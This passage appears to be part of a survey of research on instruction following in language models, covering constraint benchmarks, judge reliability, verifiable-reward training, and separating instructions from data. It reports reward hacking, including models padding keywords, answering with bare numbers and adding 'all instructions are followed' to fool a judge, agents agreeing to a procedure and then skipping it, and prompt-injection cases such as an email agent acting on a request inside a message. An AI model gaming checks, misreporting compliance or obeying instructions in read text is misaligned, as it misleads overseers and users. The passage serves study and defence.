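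The actual rate is twice the prediction because successes cluster in the same tasks. Suppose each constraint holds 65% of the time in half of the tasks and 17% of the time in the other half. The average is still 41%. The chance of meeting all three constraints is 0.65³, or 27.5%, in the easy half and 0.17³, or 0.5%, in the hard half, which averages to 14%. Constraints in the same task can be similarly difficult because some topics leave more freedom in the wording than others, or because two constraints may depend on the same feature of the text, such as the number of sentences.

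The researchers' task selection probably contributes too. When three constraints are hard to combine, eight attempts will seldom produce a response that meets all of them, so the filter removes many such tasks and keeps those whose constraints combine easily. The drop from one constraint to three could be steeper on unfiltered requests.

### Up to twelve constraints

Vasileva tested 15 models with between one and twelve constraints per prompt, all checked by programs. The 36 types of constraint include a fixed number of paragraphs, words in alphabetical order and a forbidden letter. Averaged over the models, the per-constraint rate with k constraints closely followed

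72.0% × 0.922^(k−1)

so each added constraint lowered the rate to 92.2% of its previous value. With eight constraints it was still about 41%, but models met all eight only 5.7% of the time. Here we can't just raise 0.41 to the eighth power, which would give less than 0.1%, because the average mixes strong and weak models. A model at 80% per constraint would meet all eight 17% of the time, and a few such models are enough to hold up the average.

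| Model | All-met rate | Per-constraint rate | Constraints at which the all-met rate falls below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 64.2% | 79.8% | 7 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 49.6% | 67.0% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39.4% | 42.1% | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 12.4% | 46.4% | 2 |

Vasileva concludes that failures are nearly independent. The average correlation between failures for pairs of constraints was 0.067, on a scale where 1 means that they always fail together. The highest correlations, around 0.5, occurred when both constraints depended on the same feature. But failures also seem to cluster for another reason. In the table, Gemini and Llama have similar per-constraint rates, but Gemini's all-met rate is three times as high, so its failures must often occur together. This would happen if a model refused to answer or reached its output limit before answering. About half of GPT-5.2's and GPT-5.4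 Pro's failures on prompts that could be satisfied were refusals, and Claude 4.7 Opus rose from tenth place to second when Vasileva raised its output limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens. Some of the measured decline therefore comes from the test's settings.

With each added constraint, compliance fell by about 7% of the single-constraint rate for constraints on structure and order, and by about 4% for constraints on particular words. Vasileva attributes this to how much a model has to keep track of while it writes. Leaving out one word requires little attention to the rest of the text, but a total word count depends on every word. Partial success was common for constraints that depend on the whole text. A response with 48 words instead of 50 scores 0.96 for closeness but still fails.

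Vasileva also included prompts that no response can satisfy. One pair of constraints required the word "telephone" and banned the letter "e". Models given such pairs included the required word 73% of the time and never avoided the banned letter. The checks also had loopholes. In 82.4% of the responses that passed the test for including code blocks, the blocks were empty.

She then tested three remedies, each on three models. Telling the model to plan first had no consistent effect. Having it check and revise its answer, or giving it five attempts, let it handle at most one or two more constraints. If a model succeeds 20% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The actual gain from five attempts was about two-fifths of what this formula predicts, because models tended to fail the same prompts every time.

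Vasileva puts the limit of reliable performance at five or six constraints and compares it to the limits of human working memory. But the limit depends heavily on which constraints are used. If each were met 99% of the time independently, it would take 69 of them to bring the all-met rate below half. Her easiest prompts had an all-met rate of 94% with one constraint, yet fell to the same floor as the others by about six. This suggests that the number of constraints itself has some effect, but all the constraints in her test apply to the same short text.

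### Constraints on one part of a document

A request for a long document often has different rules for different sections. In LIFT's benchmark, the model gets a topic and an outline, and most constraints apply to a single section. In one example, the section on the history of the ice hockey world championships must be in German, describe the first official tournament and use the word "tournament" at least three times. Other tasks have no outline, and every constraint applies to the whole text, as in IFEval.

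Goldstein and colleagues tested 17 models. The scores are averages over constraints, with a small weight for following the outline, so a model can score 0.9 even if none of its documents meets every constraint.

| Model | Constraints on single sections | Constraints on the whole text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.94 | 0.81 |
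| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |

Most models did worse when the constraints applied to the whole text, even though those tasks had far fewer constraints. The difference remained for nearly all models when the researchers compared only tasks with ten constraints or fewer. One reason may be that every sentence then has to fit every constraint, while a section has to meet only its own. Conflicts between constraints may be another reason. Goldstein and colleagues avoid contradictions within each type of constraint, but their pipeline doesn't check all of a task's constraints against one another, and conflicts are more likely when the constraints all apply to the same text.

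They also measured how a section's score changes when its own constraints stay the same and other sections get more. With each of the three increases in density, the score fell by 0.4% for Kimi K3, 1.5% for GPT-5.5 and 5.5% for GPT-5 nano. The strongest models can therefore handle dozens of constraints if these are spread over a document, which is evidence against a general limit of five or six.

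These results also cover the newest models of any study here, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3. The rates of meeting every constraint in ComplexIF and Vasileva's study come from slightly older models, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, so they may understate what the models of autumn 2026 can do.

### How scores depend on the judge

When a language model grades responses, the score depends partly on which model is grading. Xu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS 120B grade the same responses to ComplexIF's rubric tasks. A model's highest and lowest scores differed by 7.1 points on average and by 8.7 at most. Claude was the most lenient judge for 12 of the 14 models, and GPT-5.5 was the strictest for 13. All three judges ranked the models in almost the same order, with correlations of at least 0.97.

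Their verdicts on single items were less reliable. Two judges agreed on 94 to 96% of items, but each passed about 90% of them, and two judges passing items at random at that rate would agree 82% of the time. Corrected for chance, the agreement was only moderate, at 0.53 to 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect. These errors largely cancel out over thousands of items, so a ranking can be sound even when many individual verdicts are doubtful.

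Judges can agree with each other and still be wrong. Goldstein and colleagues compared the verdicts of their judge, Gemma-4-31B, with those of people on 305 constraint-response pairs. People rejected 78 of the pairs. Gemma accepted 68 of those 78 when given the full request and document, and 45 when given only the relevant passage and a short description of its purpose. The sample was not representative of the benchmark, but the results suggest that LIFT's scores for judged constraints are too high.

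Scores are also hard to compare across papers that use different judges. FollowBench originally used a November 2023 version of GPT-4 as its judge, while *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) uses GPT-4o-mini. A five-point difference between two papers' FollowBench scores could be due to the judges alone.

### Constraints that last through a conversation

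Scale Labs' *MultiChallenge* tests for four kinds of failure in long conversations. A model may stop following an instruction from the first message, forget a detail about the user, lose track of versions while editing a text, or contradict its own earlier replies. The researchers generated conversations with language models, had people revise them, and kept those that at least three of six leading models from 2024 failed. This selection makes the test hard and somewhat unfair to those six models.

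A judge that read the whole conversation and decided whether the response was good agreed with experienced human raters only 36% of the time. Agreement rose to 93% when people wrote one yes-or-no question per task, which a judge could answer from the final response alone. For example, if a user had mentioned a nut allergy much earlier, the question might be whether any suggested dessert contains nuts.

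*MultiChallenge Update* (Gupta and Siegel, March 2026) revised 54 ambiguous tasks and changed the judge to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which agreed with people more often than the old judge did, by over five percentage points. Gemini 3 Pro then led with 65.7%, ahead of GPT-5.1 with 63.4% and GPT-5 with 63.2%. Because these scores were so close, Gupta and Siegel wondered whether 66% might be a ceiling for current methods, but Scale Labs has since listed 71.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 75.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, though Muse Spark's margin of error is about four points.

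Models have improved most at recalling details and keeping to early instructions. Editing remains the hardest category, with a best score of 57.5% in March and an average of about 38.5% across all models. These results agree with ComplexIF's finding that remembering a constraint is not the main difficulty, at least in conversations of ordinary length. An edit requires the model to change some things, leave everything else alone, and know which version the user means.

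### Instructions about how to do the work

Agents often work under long sets of standing instructions. *AGENTIF* (2025) collects 707 instructions from 50 real applications, averaging 1,717 tokens and about 11.9 constraints each. Some constraints apply only under a stated condition, and others concern tool use. The best model in the study followed fewer than 30% of the instructions perfectly. A model that met each of 12 constraints 90% of the time, independently, would follow 28% of such instructions perfectly, so a low score does not necessarily mean that a model is bad at single constraints.

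Some constraints can't be checked from the answer alone. For example, a reader can't tell from a tiramisu recipe whether the model checked each quantity against a cookbook before writing it down. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) calls these process instructions and uses the log of an agent's tool calls to check whether it followed them. In the main experiment, six models had to go through 50 files. The procedure required them to open the files one at a time, but they also had a tool that could process all the files in one batch.

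| Model | "Check these files" | "Do NOT batch read" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 93% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 10% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0% | 90% |

With the default wording, the models complied in none of the 60 sessions. In all ten of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure in its reply and then didn't follow it. The explicit ban worked almost perfectly for four models and hardly at all for the other two, so the zeros in the first column are partly due to a weak instruction. Removing the batch tool raised average compliance to about 75%. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so current agents may comply at quite different rates.

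Compliance also depended on the task. Models recorded a reason for each decision 97% of the time when told to, but masked personal data before analysing it only 4% of the time, although no batch tool was available in that task. Shin attributes the pattern to the training reward. If the reward depends only on the text of an answer, two models that write the same text get the same reward, even if one skipped the procedure. Such a reward can reinforce written reasons, because they appear in the text, but not the order of two tool calls.

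Shin presents a theorem that this makes the gap inevitable, but the argument shows only that such a reward doesn't favour following the procedure. It doesn't show that the reward favours skipping the procedure, and the high rates under the explicit ban show that models can comply. Shin did not test the explanation by varying the reward in training. The explanation also applies less to models whose training scores their actions as well as their text.

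There is fairly direct but limited evidence that readers miss these breaches. Nine people read only the text of 29 pairs of sessions. The model had followed the procedure in 15 cases, and the majority recognised none of them. Language models given the same text were right 40 to 53% of the time on average, while automatic scoring of the logs was right at least 95% of the time. Shin argues that no reader of the text alone could match the automatic scoring, because the text need not contain the missing information. This is true when a compliant and a non-compliant session end in the same words, but a careless shortcut may also leave errors that an expert would notice. A breach can be easy to repair once found. In a separate experiment with the default wording, one corrective message made the model follow the procedure in all 30 sessions.

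## 2024 to 2026: training against programs that check constraints

A program that counts the steps in a recipe can grade a model's answers during training as well as in a test. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced this kind of training as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the last stage of an openly published post-training procedure for Llama 3.1. Its objective resembles InstructGPT's, including the penalty for moving away from the starting model, but a program replaces the reward model.

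The researchers made 14,973 prompts by adding constraints of IFEval's 25 types to ordinary instructions, and mixed in the same number of mathematics problems. An answer earned 10 points if it passed its check and none if it failed. At first, IFEval scores rose only slightly, from 81.1% to 82.4% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 82.6% to 83.2% for the 70-billion-parameter model. Some runs of the smaller model reached 84.8%, but the resulting models tended to do worse on other tests.

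### One group of answers

Lambert and colleagues used PPO, which needs an extra network to estimate what score to expect. Many later projects use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) instead. The model answers the same prompt several times (16 times in *VerIF* (2025)), and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

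Here rᵢ is the reward of answer i and Aᵢ is its advantage. As in PPO, training makes an answer's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose a user asks for a tiramisu recipe in exactly three steps, in under 80 words and without commas. The reward is the share of these constraints that an answer meets. The table shows an invented group of four answers.

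| Answer | Three steps | Under 80 words | No commas | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe in three steps, 70 words | yes | yes | yes | 1 | 1.34 |
| Request for a cheesecake recipe | no | yes | yes | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| Recipe in five steps, 120 words | no | no | yes | 0.33 | −0.45 |
| Recipe in six steps, 150 words | no | no | no | 0 | −1.34 |

The average reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.37. Training makes the three-step recipe more likely, as intended. It also makes the cheesecake request more likely than the five-step tiramisu recipe, because no check tests whether the answer is a recipe.

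All tokens in an answer share one advantage, so a comma that breaks the rule gets the same advantage as every other token. The model learns to avoid commas only through many groups in which answers without them score higher. If every answer in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. This is a problem for hard constraints. A model that meets a constraint in 2% of its attempts has only a 28% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts (1 − 0.98¹⁶). The method strengthens behaviour the model already shows occasionally, so it needs a starting model that sometimes succeeds.

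### Constraints missing from the training data

Tülu 3 was trained on the same types of constraint that IFEval tests, so a higher score might only mean that the model had learned those 25 rules. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the gains carry over to other constraints. It introduces 58 new types of constraint for a test, IFBench, and another 29 for training. The 300 test prompts combine the new constraints with unreleased requests from ChatGPT users. One constraint requires twice as many statements as questions, and another requires each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet. Leading models of mid-2025, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, scored below 50% on IFBench.

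They added up to five or six constraints to each training request, drawn from IFEval's types and the 29 new ones, and ran GRPO with 16 answers per prompt. They started from three post-trained models and three base models.

| Starting model | IFEval before | IFEval after | IFBench before | IFBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B after preference training | 81.1 | 92.2 | 25.2 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, tuned version | 74.7 | 89.1 | 31.3 | 45.9 |
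| OLMo 2, tuned version | 61.7 | 74.5 | 16.7 | 44.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base model | not tested | 88.2 | not tested | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base model | not tested | 87.8 | not tested | 53.7 |
| OLMo 2, base model | not tested | 70.4 | not tested | 46.6 |

Tülu 3's gain of 19 points on IFBench is good evidence that the training carries over to other constraints, though some of the test constraints are the same as or similar to those used in training. Both lists include a constraint that requires a keyword at a given position in a given sentence. Among the similar ones, a training constraint requires one palindrome and a test constraint requires ten. Tülu 3 improved most on word-choice constraints, from 7% to 48%, and least on counting constraints, from 45% to 53%.

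Pyatkin and colleagues also varied the training data and found that training on up to five or six constraints per prompt worked better than training on up to three, even though no IFEval prompt has more than three and no IFBench prompt more than two. The model scored lower on IFEval when the numerical limits in training never overlapped with those in the test (for example, 20 to 40 sentences in training and 1 to 20 in the test) than when the ranges matched. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked at least as well as training on the matching range. Leaving out all length constraints or all keyword constraints clearly lowered the IFEval score, while leaving out those on capital letters hardly changed it. The model therefore seems to learn a set of related skills more than one general habit of obeying constraints.

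The same programs can sort answers into better and worse ones for direct preference optimisation. When both methods started from the preference-trained Tülu 3 and used the same prompts, GRPO scored 89.7% on IFEval and direct preference optimisation scored 79.7%. On IFBench the scores were 30.6% and 29.3%, a difference of about four prompts, so GRPO's advantage is well supported only for the kinds of constraint used in training. Preference pairs are hard to build because each needs an answer that meets every constraint, and the five models that supplied the answers each managed this for only 6 to 26% of the prompts.

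### Starting from the base model

Tülu 3 and the Llama 3.1 model in the last table descend from the same base model. The Llama 3.1 model, trained directly from that base, scored four points lower on IFEval and almost ten points higher on IFBench than Tülu 3, which had first gone through instruction tuning and preference training. A model can therefore learn to obey verifiable constraints without instruction tuning first.

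The comparison doesn't show that skipping instruction tuning is better, because the base models also trained with a different template. It resembles the R1 template that Liu and colleagues tested, with tags around the assistant's reasoning and answer, and it already includes the opening reasoning tag. The base models could write up to 10,240 tokens per response in training, while the usual limit for the others was 2,048. Pyatkin and colleagues credit the better IFBench scores to this reasoning. They didn't test the base models before training because these have no chat template, so the table doesn't show how much of the 88.2% the training added. The base models may also have seen instructions with answers in pretraining.

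This training also does not produce a general assistant. On AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the Qwen2.5 model trained from its base version scored 1.1, while Tülu 3 scored 21.3 after the same kind of training. On GSM8K, they scored 15.3 and 83.2, respectively. Instruction tuning and preference training evidently contribute a lot that constraint checks do not measure.

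### Passing the check without answering

Tülu 3 scored 33.5 on AlpacaEval before training on constraints and 21.3 afterward. The drop has a similar cause to the cheesecake request's positive advantage. One trained model was given a problem about the best price for a flower shop's plants and told to include certain keywords and write at least 972 words. It wrote the keywords in bold over and over. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task.

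Sometimes the request and the constraint conflict, as in Pyatkin and colleagues' example of a tiramisu recipe in which no word may appear twice. Many models prioritize the recipe, whereas models trained on constraints tend to prioritize the rule. To correct this, the researchers brought back a reward model. An answer that met at least some of the constraints gained a point if the reward model rated it highly and lost half a point if it didn't. This kept AlpacaEval at 31.6 but left IFBench at only 30, so most of the gain on unfamiliar constraints disappeared.

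*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, October 2026) reported the same problem in frontier models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated from 1 to 10 how well a response answered the request itself, ignoring the added constraint. When given only the request, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote an explanation that scored 9.33. When also told that the response must contain exactly five numbers, it wrote only "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which passed the program's check but scored 2.00.

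Across the frontier models tested, higher constraint scores tended to go with lower answer quality. Part of this is unavoidable, because a judge that ignores the constraint will mark down an answer whose words start with successive letters of the alphabet, however well the model did within that rule. But the constraint doesn't account for the poor quality of DeepSeek's answer, since an explanation can easily contain five numbers.

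The evidence that training causes the problem comes from a controlled experiment by Yoon and colleagues. They used the IFBench training data to train Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each with reasoning on and off, and the preference-trained Tülu 3 8B. The table shows averages across these five settings.

| | Constraint score on IFBench (%) | Answer quality (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
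| Before training | 26.98 | 4.51 |
| Trained on the programs' reward | 44.93 | 2.96 |
| Trained with the corrected reward, CALIF | 34.64 | 4.59 |

With the programs' reward alone, quality fell in all five settings. In one example, the user asked for definitions of preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads, as a list with "!?!?" in place of bullet points. The trained model listed the four words, each with its "!?!?", but defined none of them. Quality fell by an average of 1.26 points even on prompts whose constraints the model had satisfied before training, so obeying more constraints does not fully explain the loss.

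### The missing term in the reward

Yoon and colleagues explain the failure with Bayes' rule. Let x be the request, c the constraints and y an answer. The aim is to find the answer with the highest probability given both the request and the constraints:

p(y | x, c) = p(c | y, x) × p(y | x) / p(c | x)

The denominator is the same for every answer, so it cannot affect which one is best. Taking logarithms leaves two terms to maximise:

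log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x)

The first term concerns whether the answer meets the constraints, which the programs check. The second is the probability of the answer if the user had made only the request, and the programs' reward leaves it out. "No. 0 1 2 3 4" fully satisfies the first term but scores very low on the second, because hardly any text answers a request for an explanation this way. The measurements fit this account. As the smaller Qwen3 model trained with reasoning off, the average log probability of its answers given the request alone fell from −1.50 to −5.91 per token, which means the typical token's probability fell from 0.22 to 0.003.

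A model can still exploit the reward after the missing term is added. A phrase that has already appeared a few times is easy to predict, so a model rewarded for likely answers can raise its reward by repeating itself. When the researchers rewarded likely answers directly, the same model's average answer grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, much of it repetition, and the quality score fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

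Their method, CALIF, therefore rewards only a middle range of probabilities. Before training, the starting model writes one answer to the request with its constraints and one to the request alone. The program then computes the average log probability per token of each answer given the request alone, and calls the results ℓ₀ and ℓ₁. For a new answer with average log probability ℓ that meets a share r of the constraints, the reward is usually

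- r, if ℓ is below ℓ₀
- r + 0.1, if ℓ is between ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ and r is above zero
- 0, if ℓ is above ℓ₁

Suppose that for the tiramisu request ℓ₀ is −1.6 and ℓ₁ is −0.9. A proper recipe that meets all the constraints and has ℓ = −1.2 earns 1.1. The answer "Whisk. Layer. Chill." also meets all the constraints but has ℓ = −4, so it earns only 1. A text that repeats one sentence about tiramisu might reach ℓ = −0.3, and it earns nothing.

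The bonus of 0.1 matters despite its size because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If four answers all meet every constraint and two of them earn the bonus, the rewards are 1.1, 1.1, 1 and 1, and the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. Once most answers pass the checks, the bonus determines which of them become more likely. This may be why bonuses from 0.001 to 1 preserved quality in the experiments.

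CALIF raised constraint scores by 7.7 points, less than half of the 18.0 gained with the programs' reward. Much of the gain it gave up seems to have had little value. On prompts that a model failed before training and passed afterwards, answer quality fell by 2.05 points with the programs' reward and by 0.28 with CALIF. Yoon and colleagues also compared the trained models with the starting models on three benchmarks whose judged criteria cover the request as well as its form. CALIF improved on the starting models in 40 of 45 comparisons, and the programs' reward did so in only 14. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model could also fully restore the smaller model's answer quality, but its constraint score then rose by less than one point.

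However, the method depends on the starting model. If that model already responds to a constraint with five bare numbers, ℓ₀ will be very low and similar answers will earn the bonus. The largest models in the experiments had 8 billion parameters, so the results don't show that CALIF would correct a model like DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### Written criteria and a judge

Another way to cover what the programs miss is to list everything a good answer must do and have a language model check each item. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues at Meta, 2025) contains 1,645 conversations for which experts wrote such criteria. In one example, a request about hiking, the criteria include recommending five to eight hikes in the Ozarks, ordering them by duration and replacing two trails from an earlier reply. Five bare numbers would fail the first criterion, since the criteria include the request itself.

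Experts can't write criteria for every training prompt, so He and colleagues trained one copy of Llama 4 Maverick to write them and another to judge answers. Training raised the judge's agreement with human experts from 0.52 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, matching o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI. They then trained Llama 4 Maverick by reinforcement learning against this judge, which raised the share of AdvancedIF conversations in which the model met every criterion from 51.4% to 58.1%. The same company supplied the prompts for both training and AdvancedIF, so the smaller gain on MultiChallenge, from 37.4% to 40.3%, better indicates how much the improvement carries over to other prompts. The IFEval score, already 89.9%, did not change noticeably.

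Early in the project, the model also fooled this judge by adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, which the judge accepted as true. He and colleagues then added two criteria for every prompt, requiring that the response be free of such self-praise and that it be complete. They report that this solved the problem, but they support the claim with examples and no counts.

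They also rewarded only answers that met all the criteria. In the tiramisu group, this would change the rewards to 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the cheesecake request would get the same negative advantage as the two long recipes. On AdvancedIF, training with this strict reward gave an average score of 58.1%, compared with 53.6% when the reward was the share of criteria met. The evidence for strictness is mixed, since partial rewards did better in one of the three categories, by 64.4% to 56.4%. A combination of both rewards reportedly averaged 55.7%, but its three category scores average 52.8%.

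Yoon and colleagues compared CALIF with a judge that gave each answer a single quality score. On Tülu 3, the stronger of their two judges led to slightly better answers than CALIF (5.43 against 5.23), but those answers met fewer constraints (26.9% against 29.8%). They did not test a judge with a list of criteria for each prompt, which may work better because the criteria specify what to look for.

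### Training for long reasoning

Researchers have mostly used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to improve models at mathematics and code, where the models learn to write long reasoning before they answer. Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* that this training makes models worse at following instructions. Their benchmark, MathIF, adds one to three verifiable constraints to each of 420 mathematics problems, such as answering in Chinese or without commas. The best of 23 reasoning models, Qwen3-14B, met all the constraints on 50.7% of the problems.

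To test whether reasoning training caused the low scores, Fu and colleagues also trained four Qwen2.5 models on mathematics and tested them before and after training. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B, the model that changed most.

| Training | All constraints met (%) | Mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.95 | 13.59 |
| Fine-tuning on long reasoning | 7.86 | 23.10 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 7.62 | 32.82 |
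| Reinforcement learning only | 10.48 | 28.39 |
| The same, with a small reward for using the reasoning tags | 14.52 | 24.80 |

The other three models never lost more than nine of the 420 problems, and one gained slightly with the extra reward for the tags. All four were bad at obeying constraints before the training. The training rewarded correct solutions but not obeying constraints, so it did nothing to preserve what little ability the models had to obey them.

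Fu and colleagues also found that models broke more constraints when their reasoning was longer. This could be because hard problems require more reasoning and leave more room for mistakes, but two interventions give more convincing evidence that length itself matters. When the researchers kept a small model from finishing by adding the word "Wait" to its reasoning, it met fewer constraints. When they repeated the constraint at the end of the reasoning, the share of problems on which Qwen3-32B met all constraints rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, although the share it solved correctly fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. A model may therefore neglect a constraint after thousands of tokens of reasoning even when it is able to obey it.

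Other results point the opposite way. Each row below compares one model with itself on AdvancedIF. He and colleagues tested the commercial models on all three categories, while Yoon and colleagues tested Qwen3 on the single-message prompts only.

| Model | Little or no reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 18.1% | 23.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 30.9% | 41.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.2% | 63.8% |
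| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.9% | 68.4% |
| GPT-5 | 75.5% | 77.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.5% | 74.7% |

The two Qwen3 models also did better with reasoning on every other measure in the study, and ComplexIF found the same for the later Qwen3.5. Results were already mixed in 2025. *VerIF* reports that the reasoning model QwQ-32B scored 82.8% on strict IFEval, above GPT-4o's 79.9%. But on the first turn of Multi-IF, a multi-turn test, QwQ-32B scored 64.2%, below the 75.3% of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

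These comparisons don't directly contradict Fu and colleagues. They show that a finished model obeys better when it reasons first, but they are weak evidence on whether learning to reason made it less obedient. The Llama 3.1 experiment is better evidence on that question. A base model learned to write out its reasoning while programs rewarded it for meeting constraints, and it scored almost ten points higher than Tülu 3 on IFBench. Together, the results suggest that models become less obedient when training rewards long reasoning only for correct solutions, and that rewarding constraints as well can prevent this. None of these studies trained the same model on mathematics with and without a reward for constraints, which would test this directly.

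## Telling an instruction from text the model is only meant to read

Training a model to answer requests creates a new risk that it will follow instructions in text it was only meant to read. Given the prompt "Translate into French: Give me a recipe for tiramisu in exactly three steps," GPT-2 might have continued with more requests. A model trained on thousands of requests with answers may write the recipe instead of translating the sentence, because a recipe nearly always followed such a sentence in its training data.

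*Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a simulated email program built on Microsoft's Phi-3. The model was instructed to summarize some emails and never act on requests in them. In one email, a colleague planning a team event asked for a message confirming receipt, and the model called the function that sends one. The colleague wasn't trying to trick anybody, but the model treated a request meant for the inbox's owner as an instruction to itself.

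### Counting misplaced answers

To measure such mistakes, Zverev and colleagues treat a model g as a function with two inputs, the instructions s and the supplied text d. They add a probe x, a short unrelated request, to one input or the other and compare the results:

separation = average of D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) )

Here g returns a probability distribution over answers, and D is a measure of how much two distributions differ, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If a program joins both inputs into one string, the two prompts are identical, so the separation is zero.

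Nobody can compute this over all possible answers, so the researchers chose probes that have a one-word answer. In one case, the task is to judge whether a text about a product launch is positive or negative, and the probe is "Tell me what a group of crows is called." A model that only judges the tone of this sentence has no reason to write "murder". Let w be that word, yᴵ the output with the probe among the instructions, and yᴰ the output with the probe in the supplied text. Over n cases, the scores are

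separation score = (cases with w in yᴵ but not in yᴰ) / (cases with w in yᴵ)

utility score = (cases with w in yᴵ) / n

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 probes placed among the instructions, and still answers 60 of those 80 when they are moved to the supplied text. Its separation score is 20/80, or 25%, and its utility score is 80%.

The test set, SEP, has 9,160 cases built from 30 kinds of task and 100 handwritten probes. The researchers put the instructions in the system prompt and the supplied text in the user's message. Each table cell gives separation, then utility, in percent.

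| Model | Plain prompt | Best prompt found | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 56.6 / 79.2 | 89.5 / 83.2 | not tested |
| GPT-4 | 20.8 / 83.3 | 95.3 / 96.6 | not tested |
| Gemma 2B | 73.2 / 36.7 | 92.4 / 15.3 | 95.0 / 30.1 |
| Gemma 7B | 56.9 / 46.7 | 56.9 / 46.7 | 96.4 / 64.7 |
| Phi-3-mini | 13.3 / 84.8 | 30.8 / 86.2 | 97.0 / 69.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 30.8 / 86.0 | 49.8 / 74.0 | 98.4 / 51.6 |
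| Llama 2 7B | 44.3 / 83.3 | 62.6 / 59.7 | 93.3 / 16.5 |
| Starling 7B | 14.0 / 86.9 | 39.5 / 91.0 | 95.5 / 77.4 |
| Zephyr 7B | 30.0 / 50.4 | 36.3 / 63.1 | 96.1 / 40.7 |

With the plain prompt, GPT-4 judged the tone of the product text and then answered the question about crows. Larger or newer models were often worse at telling instructions from text they were only meant to read than smaller or older models from the same family, perhaps because they are better at doing two tasks at once. The plain prompt is somewhat unfair to chat models, because developers train them to answer requests in the user's message, and most users who ask a question there want an answer.

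The better prompts specified which part the model should obey, and some also wrapped the parts in tags. These prompts helped GPT-4 greatly, but GPT-4 had generated much of the test set, which may have given it an advantage. An automatic search for helpful tokens raised the average separation of the seven open models only from 37.5% to 44.7%.

Fine-tuning used direct preference optimisation on pairs of answers, in which the better answer did the task and ignored the probe. It raised the open models' average separation to 95.5% but lowered their utility from 67.8% to 50.0%. Zverev and colleagues conclude that the methods they tested improve one score while lowering the other. The results look better when the two scores are multiplied, which gives the share of all cases in which a model answered the probe among the instructions and ignored it in the supplied text. On average, fine-tuning raised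 this share from about 22% to 48%. The share fell only for Llama 2, from 37% to 15%, which had mostly learned to ignore the probes wherever they were.

### Training a model to rank its instructions

A chat assistant would be useless if it ignored every instruction in the user's message. So in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to rank instructions by source. The system prompt comes first, then the user's message, and then the output of tools such as a search engine. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it is consistent with the higher-ranked ones.

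To make examples in which the instructions agree, they had a language model write a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" and split it into "write a poem", "use spanish" and "use 20 lines". They placed these pieces at different ranks, for example one in the system prompt and two in the user's message, and trained the model to answer as if the whole request were in the system prompt. This teaches the model to combine instructions from different sources.

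When instructions conflicted, the target was usually the answer the model would have given without seeing the lower-ranked instruction, or a refusal if the model could not sensibly go on. Translation and summarising are simpler, since the model should treat all the supplied text as material. To get correct answers, the researchers told a model to treat any instructions in the text as data, and discarded cases where it obeyed them anyway. They then trained on the remaining answers without that added instruction. This is context distillation, as in Askell and colleagues' work. For the tiramisu prompt, it would teach the model to write the French sentence without being told to treat the text as data.

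Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo this way and compared it with a model trained without the hierarchy examples. Resistance to lower-ranked instructions improved by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% on kinds of conflict left out of training. In one published example, the system prompt instructed the model to translate the user's text into Spanish, and that text was a command. The model trained with the hierarchy examples translated the command, while the comparison model followed it.

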